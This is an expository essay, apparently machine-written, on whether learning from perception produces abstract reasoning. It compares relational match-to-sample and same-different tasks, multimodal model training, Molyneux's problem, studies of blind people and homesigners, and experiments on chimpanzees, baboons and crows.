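# Whether learning from perception produces abstract reasoning in humans and in multimodal models

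## The question and the tests used to answer it

Perceptual learning is learning from what one sees, hears or touches, without being told the answer. Abstract reasoning depends on relations or rules and carries over to things that look different. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about whether perceptual learning is enough to produce abstract reasoning, or whether a learner also needs something else, such as words, practice or comparing examples. The dispute now matters to engineers too, because AI developers train many models on images and video as well as text, and some developers expect this to give the models a deeper understanding of the world.

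The relational match-to-sample task shows what a rule adds to perception. The subject sees a card with two identical shapes, AA, and chooses which of two other cards goes with it. One is XX, a pair of some other shape, and the other is YZ, two shapes that differ from each other. The correct answer is XX, although it has no shape in common with AA. The cards share only a relation, since the two shapes on each card are the same. If the top card is BC instead, the answer is YZ. The psychologist David Premack introduced the task in 1983, in *The codes of man and beasts*, to find out whether an animal can reason about relations.

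A subject could see every shape on those cards perfectly and still choose wrongly. Kroupin and Carey (2022), in *You cannot find what you are not looking for*, describe four ways this can happen. Some creatures, such as amoebas and earthworms, may be unable to represent a relation apart from the things that stand in it. Others may run out of working memory, because holding four separate shapes in mind takes four slots, while holding "same" and "same" takes only two. A subject might also have the capacity and the memory but never have formed the particular relation. A child who has no notion of "east of" can look at a map for any length of time and still not see that Seattle, Los Angeles, Minneapolis and Denver belong together because Chicago is east of them all, and that Boston and Atlanta don't belong with them.

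The remaining possibility is that a subject has everything the task requires but chooses the wrong feature, for instance by pairing AA with YZ because both cards contain something pointy. This choice reflects inductive bias, a learner's prior tendency to treat some features of a problem as the relevant ones. Kroupin and Carey (2021) point out in *Population differences in performance on Relational Match to Sample* that any set of cards has endless features, and that a subject can consider only a tiny fraction of them. A few practice trials might correct the choice, but they wouldn't help a subject that lacks the required abilities, such as an earthworm. So a wrong answer alone is very weak evidence about what perception has failed to provide.

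### Enough, necessary or helpful

"Perception produces reasoning" can mean that perceptual learning is enough for abstract reasoning, is necessary for it, or helps it. People often argue for one of these claims and then conclude another.

The best evidence that perceptual learning is enough for abstract reasoning would be a learner that passes a relational test on items it has never met, despite having no words or symbols for the relation and no history of rewards for matching relations. One clean case would show that perceptual learning can be enough, but not that it always is. The evidence against would be a learner with a lifetime of perceptual experience that keeps failing such tests until someone teaches it a symbol for "same". Even that result would be hard to interpret, because the symbol might have given the learner a relation it lacked or only drawn its attention to one it already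 had. Kroupin and Carey argue that most training studies cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

Those who doubt that perception is enough disagree about what is missing. In *Learning same and different relations*, Gentner, Shao and colleagues (2021) argue that learners crucially need analogical comparison, which means lining up two examples part by part to notice the relation they share. On this account, people learn relations from experience by making such comparisons, and language then helps them keep and reuse what they found. In *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child*, Luo, Li and Deng (2025) place the gap earlier, arguing that human skills grow out of "core knowledge", a set of foundational cognitive structures, and that language models lack it.

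A single competent reasoner who had never perceived anything would refute the claim that perception is necessary for abstract reasoning. A person blind from birth can refute only the narrower claim that sight is necessary, because they still have touch and hearing. A language model trained only on text comes closer to having no perception at all, but sighted, hearing people wrote the text, so a defender of the claim can reply that the model got its perception second-hand. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) takes roughly the opposite view of text, describing it as "a lossy compression of reality" that leaves out much of the world's physics, geometry and causality. This may well be right, but it doesn't show that abstract reasoning is among the things lost. Failures that persist however much text a model gets, but disappear when it gains perception, would support the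 claim that perception is necessary.

The claim that perception is helpful is the weakest of these claims and the easiest to test. The test compares two learners that are alike except that one also gets perceptual experience. For models, the other learner is the text-only baseline, which is trained in the same way but without images or video. If the model with perceptual training does better than the baseline on problems that contain no images, that is called transfer and counts in favour of the claim, while an equal or worse result counts against it. Getting better at describing photographs does not count as transfer.

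Training a model with images and a text-only model "alike" can mean giving both the same amount of text, so that the model with images gets more training in total, or giving both the same total training, so that it reads less text. A result that holds under only one of these arrangements is weaker than it looks.

### Premack's three tasks

Relational match-to-sample is the top of a ladder of three tasks, all of which seem at first to test whether a subject grasps sameness.

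The simplest test is match-to-sample, in which a subject is shown A, must choose A over B, and must keep picking the identical item when the items are new. A subject can pass without having the idea "same". *Children's representation of abstract relations in relational/array match-to-sample tasks* (Hochmann, Tuerk and colleagues, 2017) describes one way to do so, which is to hold the sample in memory and select that item when it appears again. This procedure works for any item, but no part of it represents sameness. *Spontaneous Transfer of Matching by Infant Chimpanzees* (Oden, Thompson and Premack, 1988) mentions an even simpler way, in which the animal picks whichever item feels familiar because it has just seen it.

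In the same-different task, the subject gets one pair at a time. It learns to give one response to AA, BB and CC and another to AB, CD and EF, and the tester then presents new pairs such as XX and YZ. There is no sample to remember, so the subject must classify each pair by how its two members relate. Success at match-to-sample is therefore not enough for success at this task.

The same-different task has a loophole of its own, which is widest when testers use large arrays in place of pairs. A subject might respond to how varied the display is and ignore the relations between its members. The usual measure of variety is entropy. For an array of N items, of which s match one another and d are one of a kind, Hochmann and colleagues compute it as

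H = −(d/N) log(1/N) − (s/N) log(s/N)

with logarithms to base 2 and an empty group counting as zero. Sixteen identical items have an entropy of 0 and sixteen different items have an entropy of 4, which is a large gap. For pairs, the values are 0 and 1. A subject with a rough sense of variety could therefore sort the big arrays and be lost with pairs. The formula also gives experimenters a way to catch the shortcut. Sixteen items of which thirteen match and three are odd have an entropy of about 1, the same as a pair of unlike items, so a subject that relies on variety should find both about equally hard to tell from a display where everything matches.

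Relational match-to-sample requires a subject to judge two relations at once. In a later chapter, *Sameness Versus Difference*, Premack explains why this is a step beyond judging one. A subject can check that A and A are alike by mentally laying one on top of the other, but this fails for AA and BB because the shapes do not fit. The subject needs a common code for the two pairs, and Premack suggested labeling each pair "same" or "different" and then matching the labels. A subject can pass the same-different task and still fail this one. According to Gentner and colleagues, the relation must come readily to mind for both the sample and the choices, and a subject may classify a single pair correctly without knowing the relation that well.

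Researchers disagree about how much the middle rung proves. Gentner and colleagues treat it as a real step towards representing relations. Premack says that an animal trained to go left for AA and right for CD has shown only that it can respond to physical similarity between objects. On either view, relational match-to-sample is the stricter test, provided the samples include both matching and non-matching pairs. If the sample is always a matching pair, a subject can get every trial right by choosing the matching pair, without looking at the sample. *The Role of Language in Forming the Concepts Same and Different* (Shivaram, Shao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by mixing the two kinds of sample in its full version of the test. It also argues that variety would not help a subject given only eight trials without practice or feedback, because the gap between 0 and 1 is too small to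 pick up so quickly. That argument is weaker when subjects get thousands of rewarded trials.

### How the models learn

A language model is first trained on text alone. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Formally, it minimises the sum of −log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) over the text, where each term is large if the model gave the true next token a low probability. Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the numbers further using scores for whole answers.

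Developers usually make such a model multimodal by joining a finished language model to a vision encoder, a separate network that turns an image into lists of numbers. They connect the two with a light projection layer, which converts the encoder's output into the form the language model uses for tokens, and then train the combination on images with text. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) describes most vision-language models this way. The order matters for the question of perception because the language model already has whatever reasoning ability text gave it before training on images begins. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and Oxford, objects that the images then have to fit into a scheme built for words.

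A natively multimodal model is trained on images from the start, though definitions vary. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also applies the term to models with separate encoders whose output enters the middle layers of a joint network. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) uses a stricter definition, covering only models trained from scratch on all their kinds of data at once, with no pretrained language model or vision encoder. The stricter definition is more useful for determining what images contribute because, as Tong and colleagues stress, anything inherited from earlier language training confounds the comparison.

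Their own recipe shows what native training can involve. For text, the model predicts the next token as usual. For an image or a video frame, the trainers blend the frame's encoded form with random noise, and the model learns to estimate the direction that leads from the noise back to the frame. A weighted sum of the two errors drives the training. Even this falls a little short of the strict definition, since the default version takes its images through a frozen encoder that other people had already trained with the help of language. (They also tried raw pixels.)

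Training on images can involve much less than this. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes a set-up in which image patches are mixed with text tokens, but the training error comes only from the text. The model never has to predict what anything looks like, and it needs the images only to the extent that they help it predict the next word.

Video models learn by predicting or generating video. Many work by removing noise, like the image half of the recipe above, with earlier frames as a guide to later ones. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), trainers instead hide segments of a video, and the model predicts a compressed description of the missing part rather than its pixels. A video model is not necessarily a "world model", meaning an internal model that predicts how a situation changes, in particular after an action. It can produce a convincing clip of a ball rolling off a table without giving users any way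 to find out what would happen if somebody caught it. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same distinction and notes that ordinary video generators do not respond to actions unless developers build that in.

### What counts as a planning failure

A planning failure is a failure to find a legal sequence of steps to a goal even though the rules are few and stated. This can happen in Sokoban, where the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player has to look ahead because boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push into a corner can make the level unsolvable.

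A model can fail at Sokoban for reasons other than poor planning. It may misread which column a box is in, treat a blocked move as legal, or lose track of the board after ten moves. *Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) separates these errors by testing each step on the same boards, and presents every board both as an image and as a grid of text symbols. The visual cost is accuracy with the text minus accuracy with the image. If a model solves 60% of boards as text and 20% as images, its visual cost is 40 points. Better image reading might close that gap, but the model would need some other improvement to solve the boards it fails even as text.

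### Comparing children with models

A child who fails relational match-to-sample and a model that fails a similar puzzle may not fail for the same reason, because the two learners differ in nearly everything that might matter. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) compares the few thousand words a day, at most, that young children hear with the training text of the largest language models, which is equivalent to a great public library. A child also has a body and can learn about a cup by dropping it, which training on pictures does not allow. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) contrasts the language model, which gets a correction after every token, with the child, who learns partly from whether other people understand. A child also usually wants something, such as the cup, while training only adjusts the model to reduce a number.

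These differences can remain even when humans and models behave alike, because two systems can solve the same problem, or fail it in the same way, by quite different means. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that a single model that behaves like people provides at most a "proof of possibility". Similar learning curves are no stronger evidence, since a model may acquire skills in a childlike order simply because of the order of its training data.

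A parallel between a child and a model can still suggest a hypothesis. If children grasp a relation sooner when they see two examples side by side, a researcher can train one model on paired examples and another on the same examples shuffled, and see whether pairing matters there too. Experiments on models can also suggest hypotheses about children. Researchers can train two models that are nearly identical except that only one receives visual input, which they could never do with children. These experiments can test whether perception is necessary or helpful for a model, but experiments with children are needed to establish whether the result holds for them.

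## Reasoning without sight or without language: from Molyneux's question to 2026

Nobody can raise a child without sight for an experiment, but some children are born blind. Philosophers argued about what such a child could learn long before psychologists tested any blind children.

### Molyneux's question

In 1688 William Molyneux, an Irish scientist and politician whose wife had gone blind in the first year of their marriage, sent a puzzle to the philosopher John Locke. A man born blind has learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If he gained his sight and saw both on a table, could he say which was which before touching them? According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molyneux's Problem*, Locke never answered the letter, but he was delighted with a simpler version that Molyneux sent in 1693 and printed it in the next edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*.

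Both men thought the answer was no. The blind man knows how the corner of a cube feels against his hand, but he has had no chance to learn how something that feels that way looks. The German philosopher Gottfried Leibniz answered yes. A cube has eight corners that stand out and a sphere is the same all over, whether one sees them or feels them, so a man who knew that the two objects in front of him were a cube and a sphere could work out which was which. Leibniz also rejected Locke's condition that the man must answer "at first sight" and wanted him to have time to get used to seeing.

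They disagreed, in effect, about how abstract the blind man's knowledge is. If he has grasped something about corners in general, that knowledge should apply to a cube he sees, but if he only knows what cubes feel like, he has to learn separately what they look like.

A good test needs people who were blind from birth, can gain sight, and are old enough to answer questions. Such people are rare where doctors find and treat most cases in infancy. In 2011 Richard Held and colleagues published a test of five patients, aged 8 to 17, from Project Prakash, a programme that restores sight to blind children in India. Ross's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See* describes the match-to-sample procedure. Within 48 hours of surgery, each child felt a shape made of Lego-like blocks without seeing it, then looked at two shapes and picked the one they had just felt. The children were right 58% of the time,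 compared with 50% for guessing. They had little trouble when they felt both the sample and the choices, or saw both. The researchers later retested three of them with new shapes, in one case after five days, and the score rose to about 80% without training.

This result seems to support Locke, but critics doubt that the children could see well enough for a fair test. A person can match a block to an identical block by its outline or a single corner, without seeing either as a solid object, and the children may have needed to see solids to recognise what they had felt. Their later improvement doesn't settle the question either, because they spent the days in between looking at things and touching them at the same time.

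In *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem*, Versace, Freeland and Emmerson (2024) avoided both difficulties by using chicks, which can spend their first day in darkness without harm to their eyesight. The chicks hatched in the dark beside wooden cubes that were either smooth or studded with metal bolts. Newly hatched chicks become attached to whatever is around them, so a chick that recognised its cube by sight should walk towards it. A day later, each chick saw light for the first time in an arena with a smooth cube and a bumpy cube behind mesh. Of 103 chicks, 72 went near at least one cube. Chicks raised with smooth cubes spent 61% of their time near the cubes by the smooth one, compared with 45% for chicks raised with bumpy cubes.

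The effect is modest, and the 45% is not clearly different from an even split. But the two groups differed only in what they had touched, so the chicks must have learned something from touch about how the cubes would look. Locke's answer is therefore wrong for chicks, at least with smooth and bumpy cubes, but it may still be right for people. Human babies a few hours old also tend to look at shapes they have felt in their mouths or hands, but Versace and colleagues point out that those experiments can't rule out earlier experience.

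Even if Locke was right about people, that would not show that reasoning needs sight. The Indian children could match shapes by touch before they could see, and after surgery they had to learn to connect sight with what they already knew. But matching is the easiest of Premack's tasks, so a better test of reasoning without sight is to give harder tasks to people who remain blind.

### What people born blind can work out

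Landau, Spelke and Gleitman (1984), in *Spatial knowledge in a young blind child*, gave such a test to Kelli, a girl who had lost her sight within weeks of birth. When she was 31 months old, they brought her to an unfamiliar playroom, where her mother sat in a chair. They led her from her mother to a pile of pillows and back, then to a table and back, and then to a basket of toys and back, twice each. Then they asked her to walk between the pillows, the table and the basket, along routes she had never taken.

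Kelli could not solve this by remembering her own movements, because she had not walked the new routes before. If **t** is the distance and direction from her mother to the table, and **b** is the same for the basket, then the route from the table to the basket is **b** − **t**. She needed something equivalent to that subtraction. On 11 of 12 trials she began by turning towards the goal, and on 8 she finished within the 40-degree slice of the room that contained it. By chance, she would have finished there on one or two trials.

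Further experiments ruled out sound cues, echoes and unintended hints from the adults. Kelli's paths were rather crooked, but they were just as crooked when she walked towards a sound, which required no inference. Blindfolded sighted children did about as well as she did. At two, without ever having seen a room, Kelli could apply a rule of geometry to one she had just entered, though she is a single case, and Landau and colleagues allow that she may have had some slight sensitivity to light in one eye.

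Words about seeing ought to be harder for a blind child to learn than the layout of a room. In *The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms To A Blind Child* (Landau and Gleitman, 1984), the researchers asked a blind three-year-old to "look at" things and to "touch" them. Told to touch a table but not look at it, she banged on it. When told she could now look, she ran her hands all over its surfaces. Blindfolded sighted children of the same age turned their covered eyes towards the table instead. *A blind child's meaning for look* reports the same behaviour in a blind boy of three.

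The girl also understood what it means for other people to see. She held an object up at a distance when asked to let her mother see it, but put it in her mother's hand when asked to let her touch it. To stop her mother seeing something, she put her own body in the way. Landau and Gleitman studied 15 hours of video to find out how she could have learned this. The mother tended to say "look" when something was within the child's reach, but the same was true of "play" and "put", so the child could not have learned what "look" meant from the situation alone. Grammar was more informative, since people say "let's see if Granny's home" but nobody says "let's put if Granny's home". At least part of what the child knew about sight probably came from the sentences she heard.

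In one experiment on such knowledge in adults, the cognitive scientist Marina Bedny and her colleagues described invented objects, such as a spiky green gem the size of a hand, and asked how likely another object of the same kind was to be the same colour. Blind and sighted people gave the same answers, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Blind people can't see color but understand it the same way*. The blind participants couldn't have memorised the colours of invented objects, so they must have been reasoning from a general idea of what colour depends on.

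Knowledge of particular animals is patchier. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 people born blind with sighted groups of 20 and 35. Blind and sighted people both judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. Blind people relied more on what kind of animal it was. This is a sensible way to reason and works well for deciding whether an animal has legs or feathers, but it can't replace the missing fact about bears needed to compare them with cows, which are close in size.

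In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (Speed, Poort and colleagues, 2025), 17 people who had been blind since early life and 17 sighted people rated how strongly people experience 100 things, such as squirrels, cellos and lemons, through each sense. On a scale from 0 to 5, the blind group gave vision an average of 4.09 and the sighted group gave it 4.36, a difference that could be due to chance. The blind group rated touch higher than the sighted group did, at 3.35 against 2.74. The researchers asked about "people" in general because they expected blind participants to answer zero for vision if asked about themselves. The ratings therefore show that blind people know what sighted people see, but not that the two groups have the same concepts.

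Number is a better test of abstract reasoning, because seven is the same whether one counts lemons or drumbeats. *Précis of Preservation and plasticity in the neural basis of numerical thinking* (2020) describes work by Kanjlia, Feigenson and Bedny on the rough sense of quantity that lets a person tell at once that one crowd is larger than another. They found that this sense becomes precise, and becomes linked to number words and numerals, without visual experience. According to the review *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, blind children match or beat sighted children at counting and mental arithmetic, even though they count on their fingers less.

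The evidence on number is mixed. *Early visual deprivation disrupts the mental representation of numbers* states its finding in its title, but Crollen and Collignon conclude from their review that people born blind can equal or surpass the sighted in numerical ability, even though they represent numbers in a qualitatively different format.

### Where early blindness has a cost

If vision mattered anywhere, one would expect it to matter for space. The recent results are mixed in an informative way.

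In *Adults' spatial scaling of tactile maps*, Szubielska, Szewczyk and colleagues (2024) had people feel a raised map with a target on it, then place a disc at the matching spot on an empty surface. The map ranged from a third of the surface's size to three times its size. Blind people did this as accurately as blindfolded sighted people, and faster.

The researchers also tested how people did the task. Someone who mentally stretches or shrinks the map should get slower and less accurate as the difference in size grows. Someone who remembers that the target was a fifth of the way from the right edge should do equally well at every size. People blind from early life showed the second pattern. In an earlier experiment, people born blind had made more errors, but they mixed up left and right more often, and the difference vanished once the researchers allowed for this.

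In *Early visual experience influences haptic cross-sectioning ability*, Gori, Di Gaudio and colleagues (2026) gave people ten 3D-printed solids, each with a flat plane cutting through it, and asked which of four flat shapes the cut would produce. Everyone worked by touch, with no time limit. The paper reports odds of success (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one), which convert into percentages as follows.

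| Group | People | Odds of success | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early blind | 11 | 0.38 | about 28% |
| Late blind (sight lost after about age 6) | 8 | about 1.4 | about 58% |
| Low vision | 5 | about 2.2 | about 69% |
| Sighted, blindfolded | 13 | 2.32 | about 70% |

The early blind group did barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four shapes. The late blind group did much better, and the researchers found no reliable difference between them and the sighted. Their advantage over the early blind seems to come from having seen in childhood, since most of them could now make out only light and shadow. Gori and colleagues propose that this is because vision calibrates touch early in life, particularly the sense of which way a surface is tilted.

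That may be right, but the results don't fit it perfectly. If the trouble were with tilt, early blind people should have struggled more with slanted cuts than with straight ones, but the experiment found no reliable effect of difficulty in any group. With so few people, it could easily have missed one. The task also has several steps (picturing the solid, working out the cut, and remembering the result while feeling four options in turn), and the score can't show which step failed. Sighted people may also simply have found the question more familiar, because they have seen many drawings in which a flat shape stands for a slice of a solid.

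Whatever the cause, the difficulty doesn't extend to space in general. *Missing images* (McCormick and Lange, 2025) reviews evidence that people born blind avoid obstacles, remember locations and form mental maps about as well as sighted people do, though they may take longer to learn a new place.

### Do concepts re-use perception?

Many people have believed that thinking requires sight or something like it. Aristotle held that nobody can think without mental images (*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*). The best-known modern version is the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's 1999 theory of perceptual symbols. On this theory, seeing, holding and drinking from cups leaves traces in the brain systems that handled those experiences. Thinking about a cup later means partly reactivating those traces, and combining them lets a person think about cups they have never encountered.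 The rival view is that the brain translates experience into a separate code, which resembles seeing a cup no more than the word "cup" does.

Barsalou's theory predicts that people who have never seen should have different concepts from sighted people, especially of things known mostly by sight. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (Mamus, Speed and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 30 blind and 30 sighted Turkish speakers, who had to convey words by gesture alone and then list features of the same things. As the theory predicts, blind people produced fewer gestures for animals and for large objects such as bridges, but not for things people handle, such as spoons. The two groups' feature lists had much in common, however, and differed mainly in fine detail, especially about animals. The gestures may be weaker evidence about concepts than they seem, because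 a person can know what a bridge is without knowing how to show one in gesture.

Where blind and sighted people agree, the theory's defenders can reasonably reply that touch and hearing are perception too, so a blind person's concept of a cup could re-use the feel of cups. Dutriaux and Bottini (2025), in *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, call such concepts "remappable" and test the idea. Their participants, 25 early blind and 25 sighted, memorised phrases such as "to take a guitar" and "to see a guitar" with their hands on a table or behind their backs. Earlier work had shown that keeping the hands behind the back makes phrases about taking things harder to remember, presumably because the posture interferes with imagining the action. If blind people "see" with their hands, the posture should also harm their memory for phrases about seeing.

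Posture affected memory for those phrases in the blind group but had no reliable effect in the sighted group. The effect was the opposite of what was expected, because blind people remembered "to see a guitar" better with their hands behind their backs. Dutriaux and Bottini still count this as evidence that the hands are involved. But it is weak support for the theory they set out to test, since a theory compatible with either result doesn't predict much.

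Colour is the hardest case for the reply, because no other sense can detect it. Dutriaux and Bottini cite brain-imaging studies that found sighted people's knowledge of which colours are alike in a visual area that processes colour. In blind people, the studies found this knowledge only in areas associated with abstract knowledge. Sighted people may well re-use perception when they think about green, but blind people evidently reach many of the same conclusions mostly through language and inference. Learning this way does involve hearing words, as a defender of the reply could point out, but not perceiving the colours they name.

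These results count against the strict form of the theory, which says that a concept consists only of re-used perception of the thing itself. They are compatible with the hybrid theories that many researchers now prefer, which say that people use both perceptual traces and what they learn from language. They also don't refute the defenders' main point, since every blind person in these experiments had years of experience with touch, sound and movement.

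### Taking language away

If blind people make up for missing sight with language, the next question is how people reason without language. Some deaf children have hearing parents and no contact with a sign language. Landau and Gleitman note that these children, whom researchers call homesigners, invent their own gesture systems, which develop much as ordinary languages do.

Spaepen and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, tested four adult homesigners in Nicaragua who handled money and lived among people who count. The homesigners used their fingers to communicate about quantities, but above three they often held up the wrong number. When asked to lay out as many objects as they could see in front of them, they also made mistakes, but only with sets larger than three. Their answers were close to the correct number, as if they were estimating.

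This is some of the best evidence that perceptual learning is not always enough. These adults had spent decades seeing and handling groups of five, six and seven things, and had good practical reasons to keep track of them, yet they had not arrived at the idea of exactly seven. Young children who can't count make similar mistakes, but unlike these adults, they are also immature in many other ways. Maheshwari and Barner (2026) describe a wider pattern in which people without number symbols appear to be limited to approximate quantities.

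The homesigners may have lacked something narrower than language. Their gestures let them talk about many things, but they had never learned a counting routine, in which each number has its own sign and the signs come in a fixed order. Their case also doesn't show that other abstract ideas need symbols in the same way. Separate experiments have examined whether words such as "same" help children match relations.

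But people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language through brain damage, seem at first to show that reasoning doesn't need language. Varley and colleagues (2005) tested three men who could no longer use grammar to work out who did what to whom in a sentence. The men could still do arithmetic, including subtraction, where the order of the numbers matters, and problems with brackets. Fedorenko and Varley (2016), in *Language and thought are not the same thing*, review similar cases, including people with almost no language left who can add, solve logic problems and find their way around. Brain imaging of healthy adults also shows that the areas that respond strongly to sentences don't respond strongly during arithmetic. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) conclude that language is mainly a tool for communication, and that thought doesn't depend on it.

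This is well supported as a claim about how adults think from moment to moment. The evidence shows much less about how they came to think that way, because people with aphasia lost their language after using it for decades. The three men had learned to count in words, and they could still read numerals, which are symbols too. The two sets of cases are therefore compatible, since someone may need a counting system to form the idea of exactly seven and then keep the idea after losing the words.

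The evidence from blindness doesn't have this weakness, because many of the people tested had never seen anything. They can infer new routes, calculate and reason about the colours of imaginary gems, so vision is not necessary for abstract reasoning. Some spatial skills do seem to depend on vision. The clearest example is working out the cross-section of a solid, which appears to depend on seeing in the first years of life. Still, the evidence from blindness is a problem for arguments based on the amount of visual data a child takes in, such as the one made by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Kelli, for example, took in almost no visual data but could find her way from the table to the toys at two and a half.

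## What animals learn about sameness: experiments since the 1970s

Many animals see well and have no human language, so they are a better test than blind people of whether perception alone is enough for abstract reasoning. Blind people can use language to make up for missing sight. Psychologists have given animals Premack's tasks since the 1970s, and fewer species succeed at each harder level.

### Matching single items

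Pigeons, macaques and honeybees can all learn match-to-sample, according to Gentner and colleagues. It is less clear what they learn. A pigeon trained with red and green might learn to pick whatever looks like the sample, or it might learn only to peck red after red and green after green, which would not help it when the sample is a triangle. Experimenters test which of these the animal has learned by changing the items.

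Oden and colleagues review many such tests. Pigeons often do badly with new items, which suggests that they have learned about particular colours. In one experiment, jays trained on colours could then match lines by slant, while pigeons could not. Monkeys usually cope with new items, but training with a large set helps them a lot. In another experiment, eight monkeys were trained with only two items, and just two of the monkeys passed their first test with new ones.

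Chimpanzees can generalise from fewer training objects. Oden and colleagues trained four chimpanzees, all little more than a year old, to match objects using only steel measuring cups and brass locks, which took 816 trials on average. The animals then matched new objects 85% of the time and new pieces of fabric 84% of the time, even though the experimenters rewarded every choice in these tests, right or wrong. They did worse with food, mainly because two of them kept choosing a favourite.

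The same four chimpanzees failed at relational match-to-sample. They were still guessing after 200 trials, and kept guessing through another 50 in which the experimenter pointed to the right answer. Yet they seem to have noticed the relation. In another experiment, which Gentner and colleagues describe, they played with two identical toys and then received a new pair. They spent longer with the new pair if its toys differed from each other. So an animal can be sensitive to whether two things are the same without using this to decide which pairs go together.

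### Sorting pairs, and the entropy shortcut

Many species that match single items fail to sort pairs into "same" and "different", but researchers disagree about which ones. Gentner and colleagues say that pigeons fail, while Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, list pigeons, parrots, dolphins and baboons among the animals that have passed with two items. Differences in training may explain the disagreement, since Penn and colleagues cite evidence that species differ mainly in how many trials and how many items per display they need to pass.

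Pigeons and baboons find the task much easier when each display holds 16 pictures, all alike or all different, than when it holds two. This makes sense if they are responding to entropy, a measure of variety, because the entropy of all-different and all-alike displays differs by 4 bits with 16 pictures but by only 1 bit with two. The result would be odd if they were comparing pictures with one another, because 16 pictures make 120 pairs to compare and two pictures make only one.

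In 2001, Fagot, Wasserman and Young, in *Discriminating the relation between relations*, reported an experiment in which baboons used something like this shortcut. Two baboons learned relational match-to-sample with displays of 16 pictures and could also do it with new pictures. The experimenters then cut the sample to two pictures. According to Penn and colleagues, this made almost no difference to two people who took the same test. The baboons did as well as before when the two pictures matched, but fell to chance when they differed.

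A baboon that understood the relation should have handled both kinds of sample, whereas one that relied on variety should have had trouble only with the unlike pictures, because their entropy had dropped from 4 to 1 while that of the matching pictures was still 0. The baboons' earlier right answers had probably come from a summary of how each display looked, which a subject can compute without representing any relation between the parts. The same doubt arises about artificial neural networks that pass same-different tests. Variety influences people too, but most people also sharply distinguish displays in which everything matches from displays with any variety.

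### Chimpanzees with and without symbols

Premack had taught a chimpanzee named Sarah to use plastic chips as words, including one for "same" and another for "different". She got every trial right on relational match-to-sample. Four other chimpanzees that people had raised in a similar way, but without the chips, were still guessing after 15 sessions of 12 trials with feedback on their mistakes. Premack concluded that language had given Sarah an abstract code for relations.

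Chimpanzees can match relations without language training. Thompson, Oden and Boysen (1997), in *Language-naive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) judge relations between relations*, tested three chimpanzees that had no such training but had learned to associate tokens with abstract relations. The animals matched relations as well as Sarah did, even though the rewards did not depend on choosing correctly. Gentner and colleagues add that Sarah and these three passed within 32 to 96 trials, while a fifth chimpanzee, which had never learned symbols for "same" and "different", failed to reach 75% correct in 128 trials. Thompson and colleagues attribute the three chimpanzees' success to the tokens.

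That comparison includes only one chimpanzee without tokens. An animal must also judge a great many pairs to learn a token for "same," so the practice may have helped more than the token did. Symbols still seem to help apes, but they are not necessary. Penn and colleagues cite a 2003 study by the psychologist Jennifer Vonk in which three orangutans and a gorilla matched relations between pairs with no symbol training.

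### Monkeys and thousands of trials

Monkeys find relational match-to-sample much harder than apes do. Gentner and colleagues describe rhesus macaques that had already learned the same-different task. None of them performed above chance on the relational task after more than 10,000 trials.

In 2013 the psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues tried to teach macaques to use the relation. At first the correct pair also looked like the sample, so the monkeys could choose by resemblance. The experimenters then gradually reduced the resemblance, hoping that the monkeys would switch to the relation, which still always identified the correct pair. But the monkeys' scores collapsed as the resemblance faded, and none learned to use the relation even after 260,000 trials. People who took the same test were right 99% of the time.

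Fagot and Thompson report in *Generalized Relational Matching by Guinea Baboons* that 6 of 29 baboons learned to match relations between pairs. Gentner and colleagues, who count 28 baboons, say that the six needed between 15,400 and 32,100 trials to reach 80% correct. Five of the six could then match pairs of new shapes, even when the wrong pair contained a shape from the sample, which would have misled an animal that matched by looks. They could still do the task a year later.

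Fagot and Thompson conclude that symbols help animals reason by analogy but aren't necessary. Their results support this but don't show that perceptual learning is enough. The six baboons that learned the task had earned thousands of rewards for matching relations, and most of the baboons in the experiment never learned it.

### Crows and parrots

Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggested that animals might reason better about relations if they first had the experiences that prepare children for it, although nobody yet knew what those were. A later study by Wasserman and three colleagues in Moscow fits this suggestion. In *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning* (Smirnova, Zorina et al., 2015), two hooded crows that had learned to match cards by colour, shape and number of items could then match cards by size without being taught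 to.

Next the crows saw pairs of items for the first time. In each session of 48 trials, 36 were identity trials, where one of the choices repeated the sample's size, shape or colour. The other 12 were relational trials, where the correct choice shared only the relation with the sample. The experimenters put mealworms under both cards on the relational trials, so the crows could not learn the answer from those rewards.

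In the first session with pairs, one crow got 9 of the 12 relational trials right and the other got 11. Two birds that were guessing would together get 20 or more of the 24 right less than once in a thousand attempts. Over eight sessions each with size, shape and colour, the crows' relational scores ranged from 61% to 77% and did not improve, so the crows were evidently not learning the task as they went. Obozova, Smirnova and colleagues (2015) found in *Analogical reasoning in amazons* that two young orange-winged amazon parrots with similar training also passed.

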